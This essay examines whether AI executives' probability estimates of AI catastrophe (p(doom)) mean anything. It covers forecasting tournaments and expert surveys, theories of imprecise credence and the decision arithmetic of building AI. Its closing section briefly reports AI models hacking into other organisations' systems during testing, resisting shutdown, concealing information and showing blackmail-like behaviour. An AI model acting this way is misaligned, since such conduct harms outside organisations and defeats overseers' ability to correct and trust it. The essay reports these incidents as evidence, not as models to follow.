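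The risk isn't necessarily substantial just because nobody can rule it out, though. titotal imagines asking a friend, Ed, who knows nothing about volcanoes, for the probability of an enormous eruption of the Yellowstone supervolcano in the next 50 years. Ed says 5% because he thinks anything lower would be overconfident. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high. Geologists can correct him because they have a record of past eruptions. Nobody has a similar record for AI that could show whether 5% is too high or 0.01% is too low.

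### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough attempt to find out what informed people believe about these risks was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* explains that participants could earn money for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other people's forecasts, which could be scored long before the real outcomes were known.

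The organisers knew the format had limits. Earlier that year, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had written in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments fit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and short-term questions that can stand in for the long-term ones are hard to find.

| Group | Median estimate of extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Middle half of answers |
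|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | About 0% to 1% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.25% to 12% |
| General experts on existential risk | 4.75% | |
| College graduates (separate survey of 912 people) | 2% | |

The AI experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. Estimates also varied widely within each group, and a quarter of the AI experts were below the superforecasters' median.

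Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion between the two sides barely narrowed these gaps. They say this would be puzzling if both sides were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if people look for support for their existing views when any embarrassment from being wrong is far off. The participants most worried about AI made unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

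Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the institute's announcement, one recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting their own reasoning by the time they came, and another had wanted live conversations. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. But a smaller follow-up, designed to make opponents work together, began with an even wider gap. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the "concerned" participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the "skeptical" ones put it at 0.12%. The 22 participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds, much as Hickman recommends. Narayanan and Kapoor note that many of the disagreements stemmed from differences in worldview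 that went well beyond AI.

The answers also depended heavily on how the institute asked. The 2% in the table is the median answer from college graduates who were asked for a percentage. In a second survey, the institute first gave people the odds of some very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked them to complete the phrase "1-in-X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency for a guess to stay near numbers a person has just seen. The second survey both changed the format and added examples, so it is unclear how much each contributed. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller among experts and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but a much smaller effect could still shift an estimate a hundredfold.

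#### Scoring the short-range questions

When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, it had answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Forecasters had badly underestimated AI progress. Four of the questions concerned AI benchmarks, including when a system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did so in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

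If the four questions were independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the odds of all four results at roughly 1 in 30,000. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so it is fairer to count the superforecasters' errors as one large mistake. The experts made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both had been too optimistic about climate technology, so they can't simply have underrated technological change in general. Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. But the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's forecast. Shendruk's dismissal of combined estimates is therefore too quick as a general rule. Combining forecasts helps when people make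 different mistakes, because the mistakes partly cancel out, but it can't remove a mistake that most of them share, as the AI questions showed.

### What forecasters have said since

The tournament's extinction estimates are now four years old. The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has regularly surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public since the summer of 2025. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Most of the forecasts fell far short of what AI lab leaders were warning about.

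Company leaders have so far done better at forecasting the pace of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd had argued in early 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so the results favour his view, but he also reports his own errors. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

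AI progressed in mathematics faster than almost everybody expected. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. The experts on the institute's panel later gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or help substantially, by 2040. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

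Forecasters have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario of a very rapid rise to superintelligence, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Todd points out that large effects on employment and economic growth haven't appeared either, as he and most forecasters expected.

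The panel has started to raise its forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from nine months earlier about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. On a ten-point scale, superforecasters raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts from 7.86 to 8.06. Experts also expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

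In the next survey, the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median expert's answers as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. For a catastrophe of any kind by 2100, the median was 10%, compared with 20% in the 2022 tournament, even though AI had improved much faster than expected in between. The likeliest explanation is that the institute asked different people, and the choice of experts can evidently affect the estimates more than several years of news. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on preventing human extinction.

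The same caution applies to other surveys. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a 2026 study of 272 experts, found that they gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as usual. These figures can't be compared directly with the panel's much lower 0.3%, because a catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Lists of famous people's estimates have the same problem. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists Yann LeCun at 0%, Geoffrey Hinton at about 50% and Eliezer Yudkowsky near 100%. Hinton's figure is far above the 10% to 20% he has given for extinction within three decades, so it presumably refers to a broader outcome or a longer period.

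Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least worried about catastrophe. This correlation could have either of two explanations. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or worried people may be more likely to learn the arguments, as Narayanan and Kapoor's account of selection would predict.

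### From AI progress to catastrophe

Hickman suggests that people who keep being surprised by AI progress deserve less trust when they dismiss the dangers. This is partly right, because an estimate of the chance of catastrophe usually depends on an estimate of progress. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that someone builds superintelligent AI by 2050, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if they do. Ignoring other routes to catastrophe, the overall estimate is 1%. If recent progress shows that the 20% should have been 80%, the overall estimate rises to 4%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about whether superintelligent AI would be dangerous.

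The panel's estimates depended heavily on how fast AI progresses. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The figures for 2050 were 1% and 5%. On these estimates, someone who had wrongly expected slow progress should be about five times as worried. But even in the rapid scenario, the experts were far less worried than Hubinger. They gave a 5% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2050, while he gave a more than 10% chance that everyone would die within a decade. The remaining disagreement must be about what very capable AI would do and whether people could control it, and a good record on benchmarks is poor evidence about either question.

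The tournament offers a more direct test. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 short-range questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. This is a weak test, since few of the questions were about AI and none was about AI escaping human control. A deeper problem is that the institute found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators between the people most and least worried about AI. Where the two groups make the same short-term predictions, scoring those predictions can't show which group is more accurate, and adding more questions of this kind wouldn't help.

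An AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark of ordinary forecasting questions in July 2026, and the institute now publishes AI-generated estimates of catastrophe. In September, the median estimate from four leading models was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, higher than the human experts' median at every date. The individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

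The same doubt applies to AI forecasters. Scott Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but says researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional ones. The models were presumably also trained on the human estimates, so their answers may not be independent evidence.

### What unreliability establishes

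Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to believe that nobody can check a p(doom) against experience, and the tournament supports them. Well-informed people gave estimates that differed by a factor of ten or more, and four months of argument did not change their opinions. Their records on other questions do not show who was right. It is therefore a mistake to treat the difference between 3% and 10% as a measurement.

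This conclusion is weaker than saying that the estimates are wrong. Showing that would require a better estimate to compare them with, and the argument is that none exists. Forecasters did make a large error when predicting AI progress, but the error was about speed, and correcting it would raise most estimates of catastrophe. Correcting for any selection bias would lower them, and no one knows which correction would be larger.

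The estimates' unreliability is also no reason to prefer a small number or none. The superforecasters' 0.38% is the lowest median in the 2022 table, and for eight billion people it means about 30 million expected deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against this calculation because multiplying a guess by an enormous loss can seem to justify almost any policy. But a government or company that ignores the risk also relies on a guess, namely that the true figure is much lower than 0.38%.

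Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasts to come with a clear account of the process and evidence behind them, but they don't ask forecasters to stop publishing. For executives, these limits on the argument matter more than its main claim. An executive who accepts their reasoning has grounds for explaining a number carefully, or for giving the explanation without a number if there is no credence to report. The reasoning doesn't justify answering only "very low", since that is also a forecast and comes without an explanation.

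## Under deep uncertainty, does anyone have a probability to report?

Demis Hassabis says he does not have a p(doom), and Sam Altman says he does not know how anyone could make such an estimate. If the evidence about AI catastrophe fits 3% as well as it fits 30%, any single number they gave would be arbitrary, and they may have no estimate to withhold. Economists and philosophers have argued for about a century over whether people have probabilities in such cases. Some hold that a person's choices always reveal a number, while others think the evidence sometimes supports only a range, or no numbers at all.

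### Knight and Keynes on uncertainty without numbers

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, described three ways people arrive at probabilities. A gambler can work out the chance of rolling a six from the symmetry of the die. An insurer can't deduce the chance that a house burns down, but can count fires among similar houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because too few other decisions are similar enough to this one. Knight called the manufacturer's figure an "estimate" and thought it badly misleading to treat it as an objective chance.

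But Knight thought that businesspeople do have probabilities. He insisted that the manufacturer judges both how likely the expansion is to succeed and how far to trust that judgment, and acts on both. He also thought that cases differ only by degree, since nothing is completely unlike everything else. An executive can therefore cite Knight to argue that a p(doom) isn't a measurement, but not to argue that nobody can have a p(doom).

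John Maynard Keynes supports Hassabis better. In *The General Theory of Employment*, Keynes (1937) listed some matters for which he saw no scientific basis for calculating a probability, including the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in 20 years' time and the obsolescence of a new invention. "We simply do not know," he wrote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he had argued in 1921 that people cannot even rank some probabilities as higher or lower than others. For example, if the barometer is high but the clouds are black, a walker may have no rational way to say whether rain is more likely than not.

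If AI catastrophe is like that, "very low" is as unfounded as 2%, because it also ranks the risk below other risks. "Non-zero" would still be justified, as would a few comparisons that follow from logic alone. For example, human extinction can't be more likely than the death of at least a tenth of humanity.

Keynes added that people who have to act behave as if they had calculated the probabilities anyway. They assume that the future will be like the present, trust that current prices already reflect what is coming, or copy what everyone else seems to think. Opinions formed this way can change suddenly because so little supports them. A p(doom) might be such a convention, if researchers say 10% mainly because their colleagues do. Published estimates vary enormously, which counts against a single shared convention, though different groups of researchers could each have their own.

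Keynes never said that war was unlikely, so the outbreak of war in Europe within three years of his article doesn't refute him. But governments in 1937 still had to decide how much to spend on weapons, and "we simply do not know" would have been a poor reason to spend nothing.

### What a bet reveals

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, who criticised Keynes's theory of probability, thought that people's beliefs have numerical strengths even when people can't state them. His *Truth and probability* (Ramsey, 1931) tre
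ats a degree of belief as a disposition to act, which can be measured by the bets a person would accept. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed a similar theory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains how to measure a person's credence with bets. Suppose a bet wins 80 cents if an event happens and loses 20 cents if it doesn't. Someone equally happy to take either side has a credence of 20% in the event. Someone who prefers to bet on the event has a higher credence, and someone who prefers to bet against it has a lower one. An experimenter can find a person's credence by changing the stakes until the person no longer minds which side to take.

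Betting also gives a reason to follow the rules of probability. Suppose someone has a 60% credence that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% credence that it won't. They would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. They would spend $1.20 in total and be certain to get back only one dollar.

If Ramsey and de Finetti are right, "I don't have a number" is never quite true. Almost anyone would buy a ticket that pays a dollar if some uncertain event happens for a hundredth of a cent, and sell it for 99 cents. This holds for almost any event, so there must be some price at which they switch from buying to selling.

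Nobody would be left to collect on a bet that humans will go extinct. A ticket that pays a dollar if everyone dies is therefore worth nothing, whether its holder thinks extinction certain or impossible. Ramsey's theory does not depend on money, though, because he derived probabilities from people's preferences among options of any kind. In his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, he replaced his psychological account of credence with a consistency condition on people who act to maximise expected utility, the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. One could then try to infer an executive's credence from decisions about safety and research, without offering any bets.

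In 1961, the American economist Daniel Ellsberg gave a reason to doubt that a person's choices always imply a single probability. Suppose an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet that the next marble drawn will be red than that it will be blue. But they would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

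No single set of probabilities can explain both choices. Preferring red to blue makes sense if red is more likely. But yellow wins in both of the other bets, so preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" makes sense only if blue is more likely. Both preferred bets have known odds, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90.

Such a person might pay at most 20 cents for a dollar ticket on blue and at most 50 cents for a dollar ticket on "not blue". Buying the "not blue" ticket for 50 cents has the same result as selling a blue ticket for 50 cents. Between 20 and 50 cents, the person would rather neither buy nor sell a blue ticket, so they have no single price at which they switch from buying to selling, which is what Ramsey's method looks for.

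According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many experiments have found this pattern, though it is far from universal and some experiments suggest it is less common than people usually think. The economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein offer another explanation for it. They argue that people have learned to distrust anyone who offers them a bet, and treat the urn as if somebody could have rigged it. If so, a person with ordinary probabilities could make Ellsberg's choices. The experiments therefore don't prove that people lack precise credences or that lacking them would be rational, but they do show that it is risky to infer a credence from one bet when the odds are unknown.

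### Ranges of probability

Philosophers who consider Ellsberg's pattern reasonable often describe it with imprecise credences, which are beliefs represented by a set or range of probabilities instead of a single one. In the urn, the credence in red is one third, while the credence in blue is the whole range from zero to two thirds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a belief to a committee on which every member has a precise opinion. The person thinks one event more likely than another if all the members do, and has no view if they disagree.

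In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) gives an example that makes it attractive to have a range of probabilities instead of a single number, although he rejects that view. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. There are no statistics about such bags and no symmetry to use, so 54% seems no better than 18% or 91% as the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. A range, such as 10% to 80%, seems more natural.

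The philosopher Isaac Levi held that people can have a range of probabilities without being confused about their own minds. Someone may see clearly that, on the evidence, a definite number would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". The statistician Peter Walley also thought that people with little information should have imprecise beliefs. On this view, more intelligence and computing power wouldn't help, because the evidence doesn't support a precise number.

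Given Levi's point, answers such as the 10% to 25% that one report attributes to Dario Amodei are ambiguous. The speaker may have a definite credence in that range but be unable to find it by introspection, or may think that the evidence doesn't favour any number in the range over the others. Harder thinking might produce a number in the first case but not in the second, where an interviewer who demands one is asking the speaker to make something up.

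James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, defends imprecise credences, which are ranges of probability instead of single numbers, by separating how much evidence a person has from which outcome it favors. Suppose one coin has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses, and another, which may be biased, has never been tossed. A person could reasonably answer 50% for heads on both, despite having much more evidence about the first. If the person used ranges, their credence in heads would be 50% for the first coin and could run from 0% to 100% for the second.

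Defenders of precise credences can represent the difference in another way, by how much new evidence would change the number. If someone starts by treating every possible bias of the untried coin as equally likely, one head raises the probability of heads on the next toss from 50% to 67%. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, one more head raises it only to about 50.5%. An executive who accepts this reply could say "10%, but one bad test result would take me to 30%", which tells listeners much more than "10%" alone.

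A wide range isn't always a sign of little evidence, either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two equally reliable witnesses who disagree about whether a coin favours heads or tails. Someone who hears both gains evidence but may still have a wide range. The same could be true of an executive who has read a great deal about AI risk and found that the experts disagree.

#### Can anyone's range be "non-zero"?

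If "non-zero" is read as the widest possible imprecise credence, a range that includes every probability above zero, then a person who holds it could never narrow that range by learning. Philosophers call this problem belief inertia.

Suppose someone's credence in catastrophe ranges from 1% to 30%, and they find evidence that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. By the rules of probability, their range becomes about 9% to 81%. After three independent pieces of evidence this strong, it becomes 91% to almost 100%. Now suppose their range instead covers everything above zero. The same evidence raises 0.01% to about 0.1%, but it also raises 0.001% to about 0.01%, and so on without end. Each probability rises, but a lower one rises to take its place, so the range stays the same however much evidence arrives.

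Walley accepted this result, and thought that complete ignorance is a trivial state from which nobody should expect much. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes that it is never a legitimate state of belief. Either way, complete ignorance is a poor description of somebody who runs an AI laboratory and pays people to test models for dangerous behaviour. If the test results can change how worried an executive is about the overall danger enough to change a decision, then the executive's beliefs are narrower than "non-zero", and the executive has something more to report.

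### Elga's two bets

Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton University, thinks that perfectly rational people would never have imprecise credences, because no good rule could tell them how to act. Elga asks the reader to imagine two bets on some event H, such as rain tomorrow:

- **Bet A** loses $10 if H happens and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- **Bet B** wins $15 if H happens and loses $10 if it doesn't.

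A bookmaker offers a person bet A and then, immediately, bet B. The person knows beforehand that both will be offered, cares only about money, and will learn nothing about H between the two offers. Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, because one wins $15 and the other loses $10 whether or not H is true. Refusing both earns nothing, so Elga thinks that refusing both is plainly irrational.

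Anyone with a precise credence avoids this mistake. If p is the probability of H, bet A is worth 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p dollars on average, which is positive whenever p is below 60%. Bet B is worth 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive whenever p is above 40%. Every probability is below 60% or above 40%, so at least one bet always has a positive expected value.

For someone with a range of 10% to 80%, however, neither bet is clearly good or bad. The expected value of bet A runs from a loss of $5 to a gain of $12.50, and that of bet B from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10. If people may refuse a bet whenever their range leaves it undecided, this person may refuse A and then B, and so pass up the certain $5 from taking both.

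Elga considers several rules that might prevent this and rejects them all. One is to act on the midpoint of the range, here 45%. But then a ticket that pays $100 if the stranger pulls out more toothpaste is worth exactly $45, and anyone who thought an exact probability absurd should find an exact price absurd too. Another is to let each choice narrow the range, so that a person who refuses bet A comes to think H at least 60% likely. But then someone who is unsure about the weather and puts on a raincoat would have to become more confident that it will rain, although their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

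A third rule would require people to plan ahead, or to judge the two choices as a pair. Elga replies with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. When the bookmaker offers her bet B, she stands to win or lose the same amounts from it whether or not she has just refused bet A, so Elga sees no reason why refusing A should oblige her to accept B.

#### Replies to Elga

Levi accepted the consequence that Elga finds absurd. He thought a person with an imprecise credence may judge one choice by one probability in the range and the next choice by another. The philosophers Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele have also defended rules that allow refusing both bets. This is hard to accept in Elga's example, because the person knows both bets are coming, and taking both beats refusing both at every probability in the range.

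A more damaging reply is that Elga overlooked a rule that works. Under this rule, people predict their own later choices and choose the option with the best worst case. Sally can see that if she refuses bet A, she will later refuse bet B, because its worst case is an average loss of $7.50, and she will end up with nothing. If she accepts bet A, she will accept bet B too, because adding it turns a possible loss into a certain gain of $5. So she accepts both. The philosophers Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich pointed this out, as did Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*. Elga conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012) that his argument does not defeat this rule.

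He also noted that the best-worst-case rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. An AI company following the rule might have to pay not to see the results of its own safety tests, which would be an alarming policy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects more broadly that Elga's argument concerns action, not belief. Even if no rule for acting on a range of probabilities were good, the evidence might still not support anything narrower. This seems right to the extent that what people should believe about a bag of toothpaste depends on the bag, not on the bets a bookmaker might offer them.

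Elga claims that a perfectly rational person has a precise credence, but he explicitly does not claim that the evidence permits only one. Two rational people with the same evidence might hold 5% and 25%. So even if Elga is right, the charge of arbitrariness in the argument for reticence stands, because an executive's number could as reasonably have been different. If Levi and Joyce are right instead, the executive has a range. On either view, a chief executive has something to report, unless the range is so wide that it amounts to complete ignorance.

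### Alexander's defence of single numbers

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) defends probabilities for events that nobody can repeat or model, without relying on any theory of perfect rationality. He thinks a percentage is just a more finely graded way to say "likely" or "unlikely", which people do all the time. An expert can call it very unlikely that humans will reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, but reaching Andromeda is far less likely.

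Alexander does not think a probability should show how much the speaker knows. He would give a 50% probability of heads for a fair coin, for a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction, and for an unknown process whose outcomes are arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. Joyce thinks this hides a difference in evidence. Alexander replies that ordinary words hide it too. People say "no" when asked whether vaccines cause autism, which dozens of excellent studies have examined, and they say the same "no" when asked whether drinking monkey blood does, which nobody has studied. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence there is can ask.

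This is a good answer to people who think that stating a number means claiming a lot of knowledge. It works less well for people who can't ask a follow-up question, and those who read an executive's p(doom) in a headline usually can't.

Alexander also points to Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters. If they give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached, that number has useful properties that 38% lacks, such as good calibration. If critics won't call it a probability, Alexander offers to call it a "shmrobability" and use it the same way. He then gives 20% as his shmrobability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100. But the case for 17% rested on the forecasters' record of success on similar questions, and nobody has such a record on extinction.

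Alexander's most contentious claim in the essay is that a person who knew nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%. Chugg and Masrani call this "insane" in their podcast episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024). Another objection is that the answer depends on how one divides up the possibilities. An even split between destruction and survival gives destruction a 50% chance, but an even split among three outcomes, such as destruction, stagnation and prosperity, gives it 33%.

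Chandler gives a quantitative version of this objection. Suppose someone knows only that superintelligence will take between 10 and 50 years to build. If they treat every length of time as equally likely, the chance that it takes less than 20 years is 10/40, or 25%. But they could instead think about speed. At a steady pace, taking 10 to 50 years means covering between 2% and 10% of the distance each year, and taking less than 20 years means covering more than 5%. If they treat every speed as equally likely, the chance is 5/8, or 62.5%. Both calculations start from the same ignorance, and nothing in the evidence favours one over the other, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

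Alexander says that nobody is completely ignorant about AI. People know that most technologies don't destroy the world, which is a reason to start with a low estimate. They also know that AI is more likely to do so than a new way of cracking walnuts. But these two facts are consistent with any estimate from one in a million to Alexander's own 20%. He is right that someone who has weighed the arguments and arrived at 20% can honestly say so, but he doesn't show that someone who weighed them and arrived at 2% made a mistake.

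### Acting on a range

Even a very wide probability range can settle a practical question. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100 units, and a precaution would remove the risk entirely. The precaution is worth buying if it costs less than the loss it prevents on average, which is the probability of catastrophe times 100.

Suppose a precaution would prevent a catastrophe that would cause a loss of 100 units, and an executive puts the probability of that catastrophe at 1% to 30%. The precaution then prevents an expected loss of between 1 and 30 units. It is worth buying at every probability in that range if it costs 0.5 units, and at none of them if it costs 40. If it costs 5, it is worth buying only if the probability is above 5%, so the range doesn't settle whether to buy it.

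"Non-zero" is too vague to settle even the cheapest case. A probability of 0.1% is non-zero, but at 0.1% the precaution would cost 0.5 and prevent an average loss of only 0.1. "Very low" is also too vague, because it could mean 0.1% or 2%, and the cheap precaution is well worth its cost at 2% but not at 0.1%. So a range can be much more useful than a phrase, even when its top end is 30 times its bottom end.

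Whether an executive should buy the precaution that costs 5 depends on the rule for acting on ranges. Levi would allow either choice. An executive who wants the best worst case would buy it, and would pay up to 30 for it. One who acts on the midpoint, 15.5%, would also buy it. So a listener who knows an executive's range can't always predict the decision without also knowing how the executive handles cases the range doesn't settle.

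Some people would rather have precise credences than face unresolved cases everywhere. *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a July 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post about Elga's paper, supports precise credences and uses them to dismiss an argument that altruists can never justify preferring one action to another. But precision adopted to avoid unresolved cases may be false comfort. The executive should buy the precaution that costs 5 if the estimate is 10% but not if it is 3%, and the two estimates are equally defensible.

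Altman's "whether it's 10 or eight or six" works like a range, since a precaution worth taking at 6% is also worth taking at 8% or 10%. But he has not said what he thinks the lowest reasonable figure is.

### Does building AI reveal a credence?

If credences are dispositions to act, as Ramsey thought, perhaps the public could look at what executives do and wouldn't need them to state their credences. One might think that a chief executive whose company spends billions of dollars on more powerful models must consider catastrophe very unlikely. And if a chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and keeps building, perhaps that estimate isn't sincere.

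This inference is weaker than it looks, because a decision to build depends on how much risk the company adds and not on how much there is in total. Let G be what the company's building gains, and L what a catastrophe loses, both measured in the same units. Let r₁ be the probability of catastrophe if the company builds, and r₀ the probability if it doesn't. Building is worthwhile, on average, if

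G > (r₁ − r₀) × L,

or in other words if the added risk, r₁ − r₀, is less than G/L. Suppose a catastrophe is 20 times as bad as the gain is good. The added risk then has to be below 1/20, or five percentage points.

That limit doesn't restrict the total risk. An executive might think the chance of catastrophe is 25% if the company builds and 22% if it doesn't, because competitors would go ahead anyway. The company then adds three percentage points of risk, for an expected loss of 0.03 × 20G, or 0.6G, and it gains G, so building is consistent with a sincere p(doom) of 25%. Another executive might put the risk at 6% if the company builds and zero if it doesn't. This p(doom) is far lower, but the company adds six points, and the expected loss of 1.2G exceeds the gain.

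An executive may even think the company reduces the risk, for example because it is more careful than whoever would otherwise lead the field. Building then makes sense however high the executive's overall estimate of catastrophe is, even at 90%. Outsiders judging the decision would learn more from two estimates, one with the company and one without it, than from a single p(doom).

Conduct also depends on values. Suppose one company believes that building adds three percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and considers catastrophe 20 times as bad as the gain is good. Another believes that building adds a tenth of a point, and considers catastrophe 500 times as bad. Both would build, so nobody could tell from that choice which view a company held. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey studied a more general version of this problem. In his theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,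 even a complete ranking of a person's preferences fits infinitely many pairs of probabilities and values.

Executives may also not be choosing on this basis. They answer to investors and boards, they may count their own gains more heavily than other people's losses, and they may not have thought it through. Joyce argues that one can't tell when behaviour reveals what people want without already knowing something about their state of mind. Asking executives is one way to learn about theirs.

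By this arithmetic, each company can be justified in building even when all of them together are not. Suppose three companies are building, and the risk is 25% with all three, 22% if any one of them stops, and 2% if all three stop. Each company adds only three points, so with the same values as before, each has reason to continue. Together they gain 3G but add 23 points of risk, for an expected loss of 0.23 × 20G, or 4.6G. An executive in this position could honestly defend building, give a p(doom) of 25%, and call for every company to slow down. Amodei made such a call in September 2026.

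So an executive's conduct can rule out some probabilities, though it doesn't reveal a specific one. An executive who decides to build for the reasons given here, and who thinks catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as the gain is good, can't consistently believe that the company adds ten percentage points of risk. Altman's promise that OpenAI would not take a 10% risk comes close to stating such a limit. He can keep it without a precise probability if he has good reason to think the top of the range is below 10%. But he would have to say whether the 10% means the risk OpenAI adds or the risk from everyone.

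## What can an insider's estimate tell outsiders?

Executives could decide to build AI while holding very different estimates of its danger, so outsiders who want to know an executive's estimate have to rely partly on what the executive tells them. A sincere estimate may be evidence about the danger, because the executive has seen models and test results that the public hasn't. It is also evidence about the executive, who helps decide how much danger everyone else will face.

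An executive's estimate tells outsiders something about the executive even if the number is inaccurate. Suppose a pilot trusts a faulty fuel gauge that reads half full. Passengers who hear the reading don't learn how much fuel is left, but they learn that the pilot doesn't plan to land soon, which they badly need to know if they suspect the tank is nearly empty.

Suppose an extra month of safety tests would cut the probability of catastrophe by a tenth, and a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as the delay. An executive who puts the risk at 20% would wait, while one who puts it at 0.01% would release the model now. Although both estimates may be guesses, a regulator who knew them could predict which company needs closer supervision, as long as the two executives have similar values.

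What outsiders can learn from an estimate also depends on who gives it. Evan Hubinger leads alignment research at Anthropic but doesn't run the company, so his "more than 10%" is better evidence about the state of its safety work than about what it will do next. The 25% given by Dario Amodei, its CEO, is better evidence about what it will do.

### What insiders know

AI companies usually learn about dangerous behaviour in their models before the public does. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) describes several incidents that companies disclosed last summer. In one, models broke into Hugging Face's systems, including one that OpenAI was still testing internally and described as "even more capable" than its newest release. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including an internal research model, had hacked into three other organisations during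 testing. Until the companies disclosed these incidents, their executives had evidence about AI acting on its own that very few outsiders had.

Anthropic revealed more in its prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential buyers of its shares. According to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), the company's models had tried to resist shutdown and conceal information in tests, and had shown "behavior resembling blackmail". The company also warned that its most capable models could meaningfully help people trying to build chemical or biological weapons. Anyone can now read this, but insiders also know how often these behaviours occur, what triggers them and whether attempts to fix them have worked.

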